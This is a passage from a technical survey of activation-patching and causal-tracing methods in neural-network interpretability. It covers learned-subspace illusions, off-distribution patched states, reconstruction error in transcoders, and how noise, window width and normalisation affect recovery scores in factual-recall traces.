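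At earlier sites, later layers can contribute to the excess. Tanyel and Ayvaz compared DAS with whole-state swaps at 18,221 combinations of layer and text region in six models with up to about a billion parameters. DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. After layer 10 in the movie-review example, swapping the verb's whole state moved the answer by 9 percent of the full difference, while swapping along the learned direction moved it by 86 percent.

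They then froze attention by keeping all later attention weights at their values in the unpatched run. The learned direction's effect at the verb fell from 86 to 9 percent. Over all sites, freezing attention removed 58 percent of the excess but only 10 percent of the whole-state effects. Changes in attention therefore accounted for much of the excess but little of the whole-state effects.

A rough calculation shows how this can happen. If an attention head gives the patched token a weight of $\alpha$, the token's attention score has to rise by about $\log(1/\alpha)$ for the weight to reach one half, or 4.6 if the weight starts at 1 percent. Let $a$ be the gradient of the score with respect to the token's state. A whole-state swap changes the score by $a \cdot \delta$, which is 0 if the head doesn't respond to what differs between the prompts. In that case, a swap along the direction halfway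 between $a$ and $\delta$ still raises the score by $\tfrac12\|a\|\|\delta\|$. If the increase is large enough, the head starts to copy from a token it otherwise almost ignores.

The calculation applies to the first layer after the patch. In the movie-review example, the rise in attention appeared only in later layers, and simpler measures predicted where attention mattered at least as well as the formula did. The freezing experiment is stronger evidence that attention contributes to the excess.

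DAS also changed the output at 4,300 sites where whole-state swaps had no significant positive effect, although half of these effects were below 4 percent of the full difference. The learned effects again depended strongly on the training objective. When the squared-error loss used each site's own whole-state effect as its target, the learned effects stayed close to that target.

Given these results, DAS's higher score on CausalGym, a benchmark by Arora and colleagues that ranks methods by effect size, doesn't show that DAS locates the concept better than whole-state swaps do. DAS typically scores two to three times as high. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend reporting the effect of a whole-state swap at the same site alongside every learned effect, and repeating the test with attention frozen. If the whole-state swap has no effect, a learned effect alone is not evidence that the network uses the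 site.

They describe the whole-state effect as what the network itself produces. This description is exact at a complete cut, but elsewhere a whole-state swap also creates a mixed state. The whole-state effect is a useful reference because it involves no training, but it does not directly measure the unpatched network.

### The subspace illusion

A learned direction can also produce the expected answer by a route that the network doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda called this an interpretability illusion. In their small example, which Tanyel and Ayvaz restate, a linear network turns an input $x$ into the state $(x, 0, x)$. It then adds twice the second entry to the third, so the output always equals $x$.

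The first entry varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second would affect the output but is 0 on every input, so it is dormant. Only the third entry carries the answer. The table shows three ways to swap from a source run with $x = -1$ into a receiving run with $x = 1$:

| What the swap replaces | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
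| The third entry | (1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| The part along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (0, −1, 1) | −1 |

The last swap leaves the entry that carries the answer unchanged. The direction combines the disconnected entry with the dormant one, so the difference in the first entry changes the second. That change adds −2 to the output, which outweighs the unchanged third entry. The effect equals that of swapping the whole state, so comparing the two effects doesn't reveal the problem. Swapping the first two entries separately reveals it, because the state becomes (−1, 0, 1) and the output stays at 1.

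This illusion could plausibly occur in MLPs. Their hidden layer often has about four times as many dimensions as the residual stream, so many of its directions have no effect on the MLP's output. Changing activations along other directions can alter parts of the stream that the MLP doesn't normally change.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda found such a case in a task where a language model has to choose the correct one of two names. Swapping a learned direction in one MLP reduced the logit difference by 46.7 percent, while swapping the whole MLP activation increased it by 8 percent. But swapping a direction in the residual stream that they considered faithful to the model's computation also had a larger effect than swapping the whole state, reducing the logit difference by 140.7 percent compared with 123.6 percent. Comparing the two effects is therefore not enough to prove that a direction is illusory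 or genuine.

Wu and colleagues replied that such effects can reveal real causal structure that the network does not currently use. Their reply is reasonable for claims about what an intervention can make the network do, but it doesn't support the claim that the network uses this route on the original prompts.

### Patched states outside the normal distribution

In the small linear network, the misleading swap created a state that no input could produce. Ordinary swaps of part of a state can do the same. If two entries are always equal on real inputs, copying only the first entry of (3, 3) into (1, 1) gives (3, 1), which is off-distribution.

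Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that swapping any selection of entries between two possible states is guaranteed to give another possible state only if every combination of the entries' possible values is itself a possible state. A convex set of possible states meets this condition only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes. A ball or a tilted ellipse doesn't meet it, so correlated activations generally won't either.

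They also measured these departures in language models for three interventions: adding the average difference between two conditions, inserting sparse autoencoder reconstructions, and swapping subspaces learned with a form of DAS. Their main measure was the Earth Mover's Distance, roughly the smallest average distance that the points in one set must move to match another set. All three interventions moved the states away from the natural distribution.

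Grant and colleagues distinguish harmless from pernicious divergence. A divergence can be harmless if later layers don't respond to it. For example, suppose the next layer uses only the sign of one number, which is usually large when a second number is large. Swapping in a small positive value for the first number may create a pair that never occurs naturally, but the layer's output stays the same. Activation plateaus could make other small divergences harmless too.

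A departure is pernicious when it activates a pathway that natural states leave inactive. In their example, a network has three units that output 0 unless their input is positive. It chooses class A if the sum of the units' outputs is above 0, and class B otherwise. The researchers add the average difference between the two classes to each class B state:

| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
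|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class A state | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second class A state | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Both class B states | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First class B state, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second class B state, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both patched states give class A, as the researchers intended. But the first does so through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural state, and you can't see this from the predicted class alone.

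Such a patch can also cause an unexpected change in another context. Grant and colleagues add a class C and a context variable that favours it. After the patch that activates unit 3, the prediction changes to class C when this variable exceeds 0.75, but for natural states it changes only above 1.25. Testing the patch only at low values would miss this side effect. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far patched states depart from the natural distribution and testing them in several contexts.

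### Keeping patches close to natural states

Grant and colleagues also propose a training penalty that keeps learned swaps closer to natural states. For each patched state $\hat h$, they average natural states that have the values the swap is supposed to produce. If $h^*$ is this average, the penalty is

$$\frac{1}{2}\|\hat h - h^*\|^2 - \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\hat h \cdot h^*}{\|\hat h\|\,\|h^*\|}.$$

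In a Llama language model, adding a small amount of this penalty to DAS reduced the divergence without lowering the accuracy of the swaps. Another version of the penalty applies only to the learned subspaces. On artificial data with ten classes, training with this version alone gave an Earth Mover's Distance of 0.007, compared with 0.032 for ordinary DAS, and accuracy stayed above 99 percent. The resulting directions also worked better on groups of classes left out of training.

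The artificial task is much simpler than a language model, and even a smaller departure can activate a hidden pathway. The average can also be a poor target. In the three-unit example, the average of the two class A states has a sum of 0, so the network would assign it to class B.

Another approach is to measure each patched activation's distance from ordinary ones. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, includes such a check in a software library for reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. The library estimates the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of a component's activations on unpatched runs. It then computes the Mahalanobis distance of the patched activation $a$,

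$$D = \sqrt{(a - \mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (a - \mu)},$$

which counts a departure more heavily in directions where activations normally vary little. The library flags distances above 2. It classifies a flagged patch as harmless if it changes the output by less than 10 percent of the original difference between the runs, and as pernicious otherwise.

The default threshold of 2 is doubtful for large vectors. A typical draw from a 4,096-dimensional Gaussian has a Mahalanobis distance of about $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, so nearly everything would be flagged. Researchers should set the threshold using unpatched activations that they did not use to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$.

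The effect size is also an unreliable guide to harm, because a large effect can come from the mechanism the researcher is studying, and a patch with a small effect can still cause a change that appears only in another context. Checking one site can't detect mixed states across tokens either, because a whole state taken from a real run looks normal by itself.

### Reconstruction errors across layers

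A researcher can also replace activations with reconstructions. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation from a few active features, while a transcoder uses features to approximate an MLP's output. Neither is exact, so replacing many layers introduces an error at each one.

Let $h_l$ be the original state and $\hat h_l$ the state in the run with replacements. Let $e_l$ be the error that the replacement at layer $l$ adds, compared with what the original layer would compute from $\hat h_l$. The difference $\delta_l = \hat h_l - h_l$ then follows

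$$\delta_{l+1} = \bar J_l\,\delta_l + e_l,$$

where $\bar J_l$ is the original layer's Jacobian averaged along the segment from $h_l$ to $\hat h_l$. If both runs start from the same embeddings, the final error is

$$\delta_L = \sum_{l=0}^{L-1} \bar J_{L-1}\,\bar J_{L-2} \cdots \bar J_{l+1}\;e_l.$$

Each layer's error passes through all the layers after it, so the last layer's error stays unchanged. The formula is exact, but early errors can affect later ones because they change the inputs to later replacements, and those replacements may be less accurate on states that the original model didn't produce.

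Suppose the reconstruction at each of 30 layers adds an error of length 1. If later layers preserve the lengths of these errors, the final error is 30 when they all point in the same direction at the end, but only about 5.5 when they are perpendicular. If each later layer instead multiplies the lengths by 1.2, the final error is about 1,180 when the errors are fully aligned. If each multiplies them by 0.8, the final error is at most 5. The accuracy of each reconstruction is therefore not enough to predict the accuracy of the whole replacement.

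In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced the MLPs in an 18-layer Anthropic language model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the MLP outputs of several later layers. With all MLPs replaced by the largest transcoder, the model predicted the same next token as the original on 50 percent of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or answered with high confidence.

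### What error nodes restore

For a given prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the part of each MLP output that the transcoder misses, as a constant called an error node. They also fix the attention weights and normalisation factors. The resulting model reproduces every activation and logit of the original on that prompt. Even a transcoder that always output zero would achieve this match, because the error nodes would supply the whole MLP output, so the match is not evidence for the features.

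A better test is whether the two models respond to a change in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues changed an activation in both and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancy was therefore about 63 percent (√0.4) as long as the effect itself.

The disagreement increased over later layers. The direction of the effect gradually became less accurate, but its length could become badly wrong, especially with larger sets of features. Ameisen and colleagues suspect the cause is the fixed normalisation factors, which can't adjust when a patch lengthens the state.

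Other tests were more encouraging. Ameisen and colleagues removed individual features on 20 prompts and measured the effects on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence their method predicted. This suggests the method can identify many important connections even when it poorly predicts the size of a change over many layers. But the comparisons held attention fixed in the original model too, so they leave out the changes in attention that contributed so much to the learned directions' excess.

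Error nodes can hide part of the mechanism. With a cross-layer transcoder, 61 percent of the weighted influence from the input to the output travelled along paths without error nodes, compared with 37 percent when each layer had a separate transcoder. The cross-layer transcoder also produced shorter paths, which gives errors fewer chances to enter. On a deliberately garbled request for malware, almost all the nodes at the garbled words were error nodes, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace why the model refused.

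Later work suggests that these errors are partly systematic. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments by Engels and colleagues on sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 models. A linear function of the activation predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the entries of the error, on average. Larger and smaller autoencoders also tended to perform poorly on the same contexts. Errors with a consistent structure might point in similar directions across layers and accumulate faster than independent ones, but the experiments did not test this.

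The size of an error is also a poor guide to its effect. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment that split concept vectors into a small component, containing 6 to 7 percent of their variance, and the remainder. Swapping the small component placed the new concept among the model's top five outputs in 59 percent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5 percent. A reconstruction could therefore preserve most of the variance and still lose the part that matters for a behaviour.

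To patch a single feature without adding the reconstruction error, a researcher can insert only the change in the reconstruction. If $z$ holds the original feature values, $z'$ the altered ones and $D$ is the function that turns them back into an activation, the patched activation is

$$h + D(z') - D(z).$$

When $z' = z$, this leaves the model unchanged. A separate test, inserting the full reconstruction $D(z)$ at that site alone, measures how much the missing part affects the output.

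## Reading a causal trace when later layers amplify

Causal tracing gives every layer and token a score that depends both on how much the patch changed the activation and on what later layers did with that change. A site can therefore score highly mainly because of its position, so the highest score does not necessarily show where the network stores or computes the answer.

### The original factual-recall experiment

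In 2022, Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 factual statements through GPT-2 XL, a model with 48 layers. One prompt was "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle". They added noise of three standard deviations to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the clean state at one layer and one token at a time and recorded how much the probability of that answer rose.

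On average, the noise lowered this probability by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the state at the last subject token in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points, nearly half of the loss, and this early site was the new discovery. Restoring the state at the last token of the prompt in the final layers also had a strong effect, which is unsurprising because the model computes its prediction there.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" restored the outputs of the MLPs and of attention separately to find out which part of a layer mattered. A single layer adds little, so it restored windows of about ten neighbouring layers at once. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 percentage points of the correct answer's probability, while restoring the attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

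To measure how much these effects depended on later MLPs, Meng and colleagues restored the state at the last subject token but held that token's later MLP outputs at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states in higher layers kept most of theirs. Holding the attention outputs fixed instead did not produce this difference between layers.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that middle-layer MLPs recall facts about the subject and that attention in higher layers copies them to the last token. It conjectures that any one of the middle MLPs, not just the one in layer 15, could store a given fact equally well.

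### Patch difference times downstream response

The effect of any patch on the readout $y$ is the product of two factors:

$$\Delta y = \|\delta\| \times r, \qquad r = \frac{\bar w \cdot \delta}{\|\delta\|}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the patch difference, and $\bar w$ is the gradient of the readout with respect to the patched activation, averaged along the line from the unpatched to the patched value. The downstream response $r$ is the change in the readout per unit length of the patch difference. Dividing the measured effect by the length of the patch difference gives $r$ without computing a gradient. The recovery score is $r$ times the length of the patch difference, divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted results.

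Holding the later MLPs fixed did not change the patch difference, but it removed part of the downstream response. The low layers' scores in GPT-2 XL therefore came mostly from how later MLPs responded to the restored state.

Suppose the MLPs in layers 10 and 18 each write a difference of length 1 at the same token and in the same direction, and each layer from 11 to 18 multiplies incoming differences in this direction by 1.2. By the output of layer 18, the earlier difference has grown to $1.2^8$, or about 4.3. If the later patch changes the logit difference by 1 and the gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 5, the later site scores 0.2 and the earlier one 0.86.

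The larger score is a correct measurement. Restoring the earlier MLP brings back 4.3 times as much of the answer, so it is the better site for changing the output with a small intervention. The later layers' response is arguably also part of the mechanism. If an early state identifies the subject and later MLPs turn it into a fact, we should expect them to respond strongly to that state.

Both MLPs wrote the same vector, so an observer could decode the same information from either. The earlier MLP's higher score therefore does not show that it holds more information. If the MLPs wrote the same vectors but each layer multiplied the direction by 0.8 instead, the ranking would reverse, and the earlier site would score only a sixth as much as the later one.

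In a known case of this kind, patching the MLPs in GPT-2's first three layers has a large effect because the first MLP strongly influences the output on any task. Zhang and Nanda point this out and set that peak aside when looking for factual recall.

The problem is greatest when comparing the outputs of single components, such as MLPs or attention heads, because each adds a new difference at its own depth. Whole states already contain the growth from earlier layers, and at a complete cut this growth exactly makes up for having fewer later layers to amplify the difference.

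A researcher can remove the effect of patch size by rescaling patches to the same length. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) does this in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP in such a model consists of many smaller networks called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them, here 8 of 128. After adding noise to the subject, Lu and colleagues restored one expert's contribution in layer 44 and compared the effect with that of restoring the expert in the same layer whose router weight was most similar.

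| | Selected expert | Comparison expert |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference restored, original patches | 0.513 | 0.054 |
| Logit difference restored, equal lengths | 0.239 | 0.051 |

About half of the selected expert's effect came from the length of its patch. When both patches had the same length, the selected expert still had 4.7 times the effect of the other expert. Both patches passed through the same later layers, so the remaining advantage must come from their directions. Comparing patches within one layer avoids the problem in the worked example, where the two sites were eight layers apart.

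The exact peak can also change with the prompts. In the model Mixtral, Lu and colleagues chose layer 19 because it scored highest on one half of their prompts. On the other half, layer 21 restored slightly more than layer 19 (0.496 against 0.457). They therefore describe layer 19 as part of a broad band of middle layers.

### Noise strength and token swaps

Stronger noise usually lengthens the patch difference. It also moves the receiving run to different states, where later layers may respond differently. Meng and colleagues reported that their results held up under different noise settings. Lu and colleagues checked this for the Qwen3 expert by repeating the experiment at four noise levels, without choosing a new layer or expert:

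| Noise, in standard deviations | Drop in logit difference | Amount restored | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | 0.098 | 7.8% |
| 2 | 4.91 | 0.406 | 8.3% |
| 3 | 5.70 | 0.459 | 8.1% |
| 4 | 6.00 | 0.478 | 8.0% |

The amount restored rose almost fivefold, but its share of the drop between the runs stayed close to 8 percent. Dividing by that drop therefore removed nearly all the dependence on noise strength. Most of the increase happened between one and two standard deviations, so the exact value hardly matters around the usual choice of three. The test used the same layer throughout, so it doesn't show whether weaker noise would have moved the peak to another layer.

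Replacing the noise with a token swap can change a trace much more. Zhang and Nanda (2023) restored five neighbouring MLPs at a time in GPT-2 XL, using 145 pairs of factual prompts. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, but that peak barely stood out with swaps, whether they measured probability or logit difference.

The contrast may arise partly because swapping the landmarks preserves whatever they have in common. Noise can remove even the information that the subject is a landmark, and restoring the clean activation brings that information back. A taller peak under noise could therefore partly reflect more general processing of the subject.

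Other evidence suggests that noise disrupts mechanisms the researcher wants to study. Zhang and Nanda also used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which the model should complete with "Mary". One attention head in the first layer of GPT-2 small normally helps by marking that "John" occurs twice. When they added noise to the second "John", the head's attention pattern largely disappeared, and restoring its output appeared to harm the answer. They saw no such harm when they used swaps instead of noise. The choice of corruption changed the sign of the effect, and rescaling cannot correct a change of sign.

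For this reason they recommend swaps, which keep the corrupted prompt within the range of ordinary text. Swaps suit questions about what distinguishes two answers, but a researcher who wants to find everything the model does with a subject needs a comparison that removes more.

### Window width

Restoring several layers together reveals small contributions but makes it harder to tell which layers they come from. A ten-layer window centred on layer 15 covers roughly layers 10 to 20, about a fifth of the layers in GPT-2 XL.

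A window also changes how the restored layers affect one another. Suppose that five neighbouring MLPs each have a patch difference of length 1, all in the same direction, and that each MLP would normally respond to an incoming difference by adding 0.2 times its length. Patching the layers one at a time and adding up the results gives

$$1.2^4 + 1.2^3 + 1.2^2 + 1.2 + 1 \approx 7.4.$$

Patching all five at once gives only 5, because the patch fixes each MLP's output and prevents it from responding to the others. If each MLP instead subtracted 0.2 times the incoming difference, the effects of patching them separately would add up to about 3.4, and patching all five at once would still give 5.

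Zhang and Nanda found that restoring a window of layers together produced a more pronounced peak than adding up the effects of restoring each layer alone. Simple amplification between neighbouring MLPs would tend to make the summed effects peak more. The result could arise because layers counteract a change to one of their neighbours. It could also arise from activation plateaus, if restoring one layer leaves the state on a plateau and restoring five moves it off. Running both versions and reporting the window width lets readers see how much of a peak depends on restoring the layers together.

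### Probability and logit difference

Meng and colleagues measured effects by the probability of the right answer. Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference instead, partly because probability can hide components that work against the answer. Suppose the model chooses between two words and the logit difference in the corrupted run is −3, so the right word has a probability of 4.7 percent. A patch that adds 2 to the logit difference raises the probability to 26.9 percent, and one that subtracts 2 lowers it to 0.7 percent. The two effects are the same size in logits, but the probability rises by 22 percentage points in the first case and falls by only 4 in the second.

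In a causal trace, the corrupted run usually starts from a low probability, so helpful sites stand out and harmful ones nearly disappear. Converting logits to probabilities also exaggerates differences between helpful sites. If one patch adds 1 to the logit difference and another adds 3, the probability rises by 7 points for the first and 45 for the second, so a threefold difference in logit effect becomes a more than sixfold difference in probability effect.

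### Small gaps magnify errors

The recovery score divides by the difference between the clean and corrupted results. An error of size $e$ in the patched result therefore becomes an error of

$$\frac{e}{|\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}|}$$

in the score. With a gap of 8 logits, an error of 0.5 changes the score by about 0.06. With a gap of 0.5, the same error changes it by 1, the entire distance between no recovery and full recovery.

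Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, prove a related inequality for sets of attention heads. They gave Pythia-410M long sequences of the symbols B and C and measured how the model's preference between two answer words changed with the number of each. Let $\Delta$ be this change in the unpatched model. A simple prediction $F$ adds up how strongly the chosen heads' outputs push towards one answer, ignoring any response from later layers. If the measured effects of removing or swapping the heads differ from $F$ by at most $\varepsilon$, the normalised score $Q$ satisfies

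$$\left|\,Q - \left(1 - \frac{|\Delta - F|}{|\Delta|}\right)\right| \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{|\Delta|}.$$

The expression in parentheses is the score that the simple prediction implies. The inequality limits how far the real score can be from it, and the limit loosens as $\Delta$ gets smaller. The four arrangements of symbols in their main experiment had very different values of $\Delta$. The last column shows the limit for an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 logits, chosen here as an illustration:

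| Order of the symbols | $\Delta$ | Largest possible error in the score |
|---|---|---|
| All B first | 0.239 | 0.42 |
| Alternating | 1.659 | 0.06 |
| All C first | 1.965 | 0.05 |
| Random | 3.184 | 0.03 |

The most striking result came from the arrangement with the smallest $\Delta$, which put all the Bs first. Swapping a single head's output there gave a recovery score of 0.974, while the other arrangements took between 3 and 12 heads. That score corresponds to an average mismatch of only 0.006 logits. The main experiment used bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which neighbouring values between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. If the logits were in that format, rounding alone could affect a mismatch this small. Li and colleagues also ran separate checks in 32-bit precision.

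Averaging per-prompt scores makes the problem worse. Suppose one prompt has a gap of 8 and a patch effect of 2, and another has a gap of 0.1 and an effect of 0.5. Dividing each effect by its gap gives scores of 0.25 and 5, which average 2.6, while dividing the total effect by the total gap gives 0.31. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* normalises each fact before averaging because the gap varies widely between models. This makes models easier to compare, but it gives facts with tiny gaps a large influence unless the researcher excludes them.

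Some studies limit this influence. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) found that gaps near zero produced very large scores, so they replaced scores below the 5th percentile or above the 95th with the values at those percentiles. Lu and colleagues required a clean logit difference of at least 1 and a drop of at least 0.5 under noise. To find 256 usable facts, they had to scan 390 for Qwen3 and 581 for Mixtral. Such filters stabilise the scores, but the results then apply only to facts that the model recalls well and that noise disrupts. Reporting the raw effect next to the score avoids much of the difficulty.

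### Scores above 1

Three papers from 2026 give different explanations for recovery scores above 1. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* treats them as proof of a faulty patch. Pradhan and Goley describe them as amplification beyond the clean result. In *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, Khemais attributes them to redundancy, meaning that several components can each supply the answer.

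In a linear network, the gap between the clean and corrupted results is the sum of the effects of the patched site and of everything else that differs between the runs. The site can therefore score above 1 only if the other differences push the output the opposite way. A gain that multiplies all these effects equally cancels out of the score. Amplification can explain a score above 1 only if it depends on the activations, so that later layers respond more strongly to the mixture of clean and corrupted activations than they would in a linear network.

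Pradhan and Goley gave Qwen 32B a group chat in which four sources disagreed about a number. They added noise to the words describing one source's method, then restored them layer by layer. Some scores were above 1, but they did not test whether amplification was the cause. Opposing effects can also arise when a fixed boundary between sites splits a technical phrase in two. In some of their prompts, restoring one half of such a phrase moved the model's estimate towards the clean result, and restoring the other half moved it away.

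Redundancy alone does not explain these scores. In the additive model that Khemais studies, patching a component changes the readout by the difference between its values in the two runs, while deleting it removes its whole value in the receiving run. In one example, the receiving run has a readout of −1, the other run has a readout of 2, and two components each differ by 1.5 between the runs. Patching either one raises the readout to 0.5 and flips the decision, while deleting either one raises it only to −0.5 and leaves the decision unchanged. A patch can therefore flip a decision that survives deletion of the same component. But each patch closes only half of the gap between the runs, so its recovery score is 0.5, well below 1.

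The evidence for a faulty patch in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* is also mixed. The paper compares runs that share a question but end in a right or wrong answer token, and patches the state entering each layer. StableLM-2's recovery score was about 1 at every layer, and 1.38 on one group of questions. The paper excludes this model on the grounds that a valid patch cannot recover the answer from the input to the first layer.

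But the runs differ only in their last token, so restoring that token's input to the first layer is the same as restoring the token itself. If the patch replaces the token's whole state, it forms a complete cut and should score exactly 1 at every layer. The score of 1.38 does point to an error. The scores of about 0 in LLaMA-2 and the low scores in Mistral point to errors for the same reason, though the paper treats them as evidence that no single layer accounts for the answer.

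Three patches at the same layer can separate these explanations. The first swaps the states of all tokens, which must give a score of 1 for next-token predictions. The second is the original patch, which puts the clean activation into the corrupted run. The third does the reverse, putting the site's corrupted activation into the clean run. In a linear network, the scores of the second and third patched runs add up to 1. For a site that scores 1.2, the results might look like this:

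| Explanation | All states swapped | Clean site in corrupted run | Corrupted site in clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty patch | Usually not 1 | 1.2 | Unreliable |
| Other parts oppose the site | 1 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| Other parts can also supply the answer | 1 | 1.2 | Near 1 |
| Later layers respond more strongly to the mixed state | 1 | 1.2 | In between, such as 0.3 |

The last two rows can overlap, because redundancy may accompany a score above 1 without causing it. Before running any of these tests, a researcher should check that the gap is not close to zero. If it is, a small measurement error could produce a score of 1.2.

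One of the small transformers that Khemais trained comes close to matching the third row. Patching one MLP gave a median score of 1.043 over 20 pairs of inputs. Removing the relevant directions from the weights that feed the same site still left 57 percent of answers correct, so the rest of the network could often produce the right answer without this site. But deleting directions from weights differs from inserting a corrupted activation, so the experiment does not replace the third patch.

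Li and colleagues use a score that penalises overshoot, so a patch that recovers 1.2 times the gap scores the same as one that recovers 0.8 times. This is sensible when the goal is to find components that reproduce an effect accurately, but it can hide opposing components unless the researcher also reports whether each patch overshot or undershot.

### Traces as guides to editing

If a trace located stored facts, editing the weights at its peak should work better than editing elsewhere. Meng and colleagues tested their account with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the weights of one middle-layer MLP so that the model gives a new answer about a subject. On a test with 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer reached 99.6 percent, so ROME's success rate alone is weak evidence of where the fact was stored.

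Hase and colleagues (2023) compared tracing with editing and found that the site with the largest tracing effect need not be the best one to edit. This makes a high tracing score weaker evidence that a fact is stored at that site. The trace can still be correct, because restoring an old activation and writing a new fact are different interventions. ROME searches for a vector that makes the model produce the new answer. It can find directions that later layers amplify, even at a layer that contributes little to recalling the original fact.

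*What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) questioned whether successful edits change knowledge at all. After an edit that makes Rome the capital of Canada, the model should also agree that Rome is the city whose country is Canada. If an edit changes what a dentist treats, the change should apply to both "toothache" and "tooth pain". The editing method ROME failed both kinds of test. Niu, Liu and colleagues also used a method designed to find facts to trace the difference between "this" or "that" and "these" or "those" to two neurons in BERT. They argue that MLPs store patterns of word use, which a model can express without having a consistent belief.

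Their tests are evidence against the claim that an edit replaces a complete fact. They are weaker evidence about where the fact is stored, because a model could store "Canada's capital is Ottawa" and the reverse statement in different places. Editing the correct place for one statement would then fail to change the other.

More recent results support a limited use of traces. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* studied models that fill in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. Tracing pointed to MLPs in the early and middle layers at the last subject token, as in ordinary language models, and editing also worked best at that token. But editing succeeded across a broad range of layers that overlapped the traced layers without matching them exactly, so the researchers chose the layers by testing edits directly.

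Edits at the same location worked in both types of model when the new answer was a single token, but they deteriorated much faster in the diffusion models as the answer grew longer. The editing method had computed the new vector only for a fully masked answer, but the model later had to continue from partly filled ones. Including those intermediate states when computing the edit restored much of the performance. No change in the trace could have revealed this cause, because it arose after the model had produced its first answer token.

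### Sensitivity, patching and repair

In August 2026, *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* compared three ways of finding the layers responsible for a failure. The researchers added noise, such as typing and scanning errors, to maths problems. For each layer, they measured how much its average state changed direction, how often restoring its clean state corrected the answer, and how much a small trained adapter placed there improved accuracy on the noisy problems.

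The change in direction and the success of patching were greatest at different layers. In Phi-3.5 and Llama-3, the correlation between them was between −0.72 and −0.88. In Llama-3, patching worked best at layer 1, where the damage to the input had changed the states least. This is possible because the change in direction reflects only the difference between the runs, while the success of a patch also depends on how all later layers respond.

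Early patches have a further advantage when the model generates its solution, because each new token attends to the prompt's states in every layer. A patch at layer 28 leaves the states in the first 27 layers corrupted, and new tokens can still attend to them, whereas a patch at layer 1 leaves almost no corrupted states. Early layers could therefore score higher even if no layer amplified anything.

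The correlations are weak evidence because neighbouring layers have similar values. The paper estimates that each comparison contains only about three to five independent data points. The result for Phi-3.5 is also puzzling, because the paper describes the changes in that model as largest in the early layers, where patching also worked best.

To check the method, the researchers restored the clean states at all layers and required this to repair at least 80 percent of failures. Phi-3.5 reached 100 percent and Llama-3 reached 90 percent. Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral stayed between 60 and 67 percent or were unstable, so the paper treats their results as exploratory. The larger Qwen2.5-14B passed with 85 percent. In that model, patches repaired 73 percent of failures in the first third of the network, 71 percent in the middle third and 42 percent in the last, although random patches also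 repaired 20.5 percent.

The adapter experiment provides stronger evidence because it tests a prediction. On the maths problems, adapters at the layers the diagnostics had flagged lowered accuracy the most in every model with usable results. In Qwen2.5-7B, adapters in layers 8 to 11 lowered it by 7.8 percentage points. Adapters in the deepest layers worked best, but their gains over using no adapter were small. The pattern was much weaker on multiple-choice questions.

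The researchers attribute the damage to what they call cascade disruption. A patch restores a state that the network produced itself, and only in the run being repaired. An adapter stays active on every input, including clean ones, and all later layers must process the change it introduces. They found that the total change on clean inputs was largest for the earliest adapters. This is partly because an early adapter has more later layers over which the change is summed, but the loss of accuracy, which is measured separately, supports the same explanation. A strong downstream response makes an early site effective for a patch that supplies exactly the right state but risky for an adapter that supplies a slightly wrong one.

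## Testing whether a patch's effect depends on the rest of the network

The Jacobians in the propagation formula depend on the network's full state, so a patch's effect can change with the prompt or when a researcher alters a second site in the same run.

### High gain and curvature

High gain alone does not make a patch's effect depend on context. Let $m$ be what the patched component adds to the residual stream, $b$ everything else there, and $z = m + b$. Suppose $m$ and $b$ are both 0 in the corrupted run and both 1 in the clean run. The table compares a steep linear readout with a gently curved one:

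| Readout | Both corrupted | Only $m$ clean | Only $b$ clean | Both clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100z$ | 0 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| $z^2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |

Making $m$ clean adds 100 to the linear readout whatever the value of $b$. It adds 1 to the curved readout if $b$ is corrupted and 3 if $b$ is clean, because the slope of $z^2$ increases with $z$. The effect on the curved readout therefore depends on the rest of the network, which is called an interaction.

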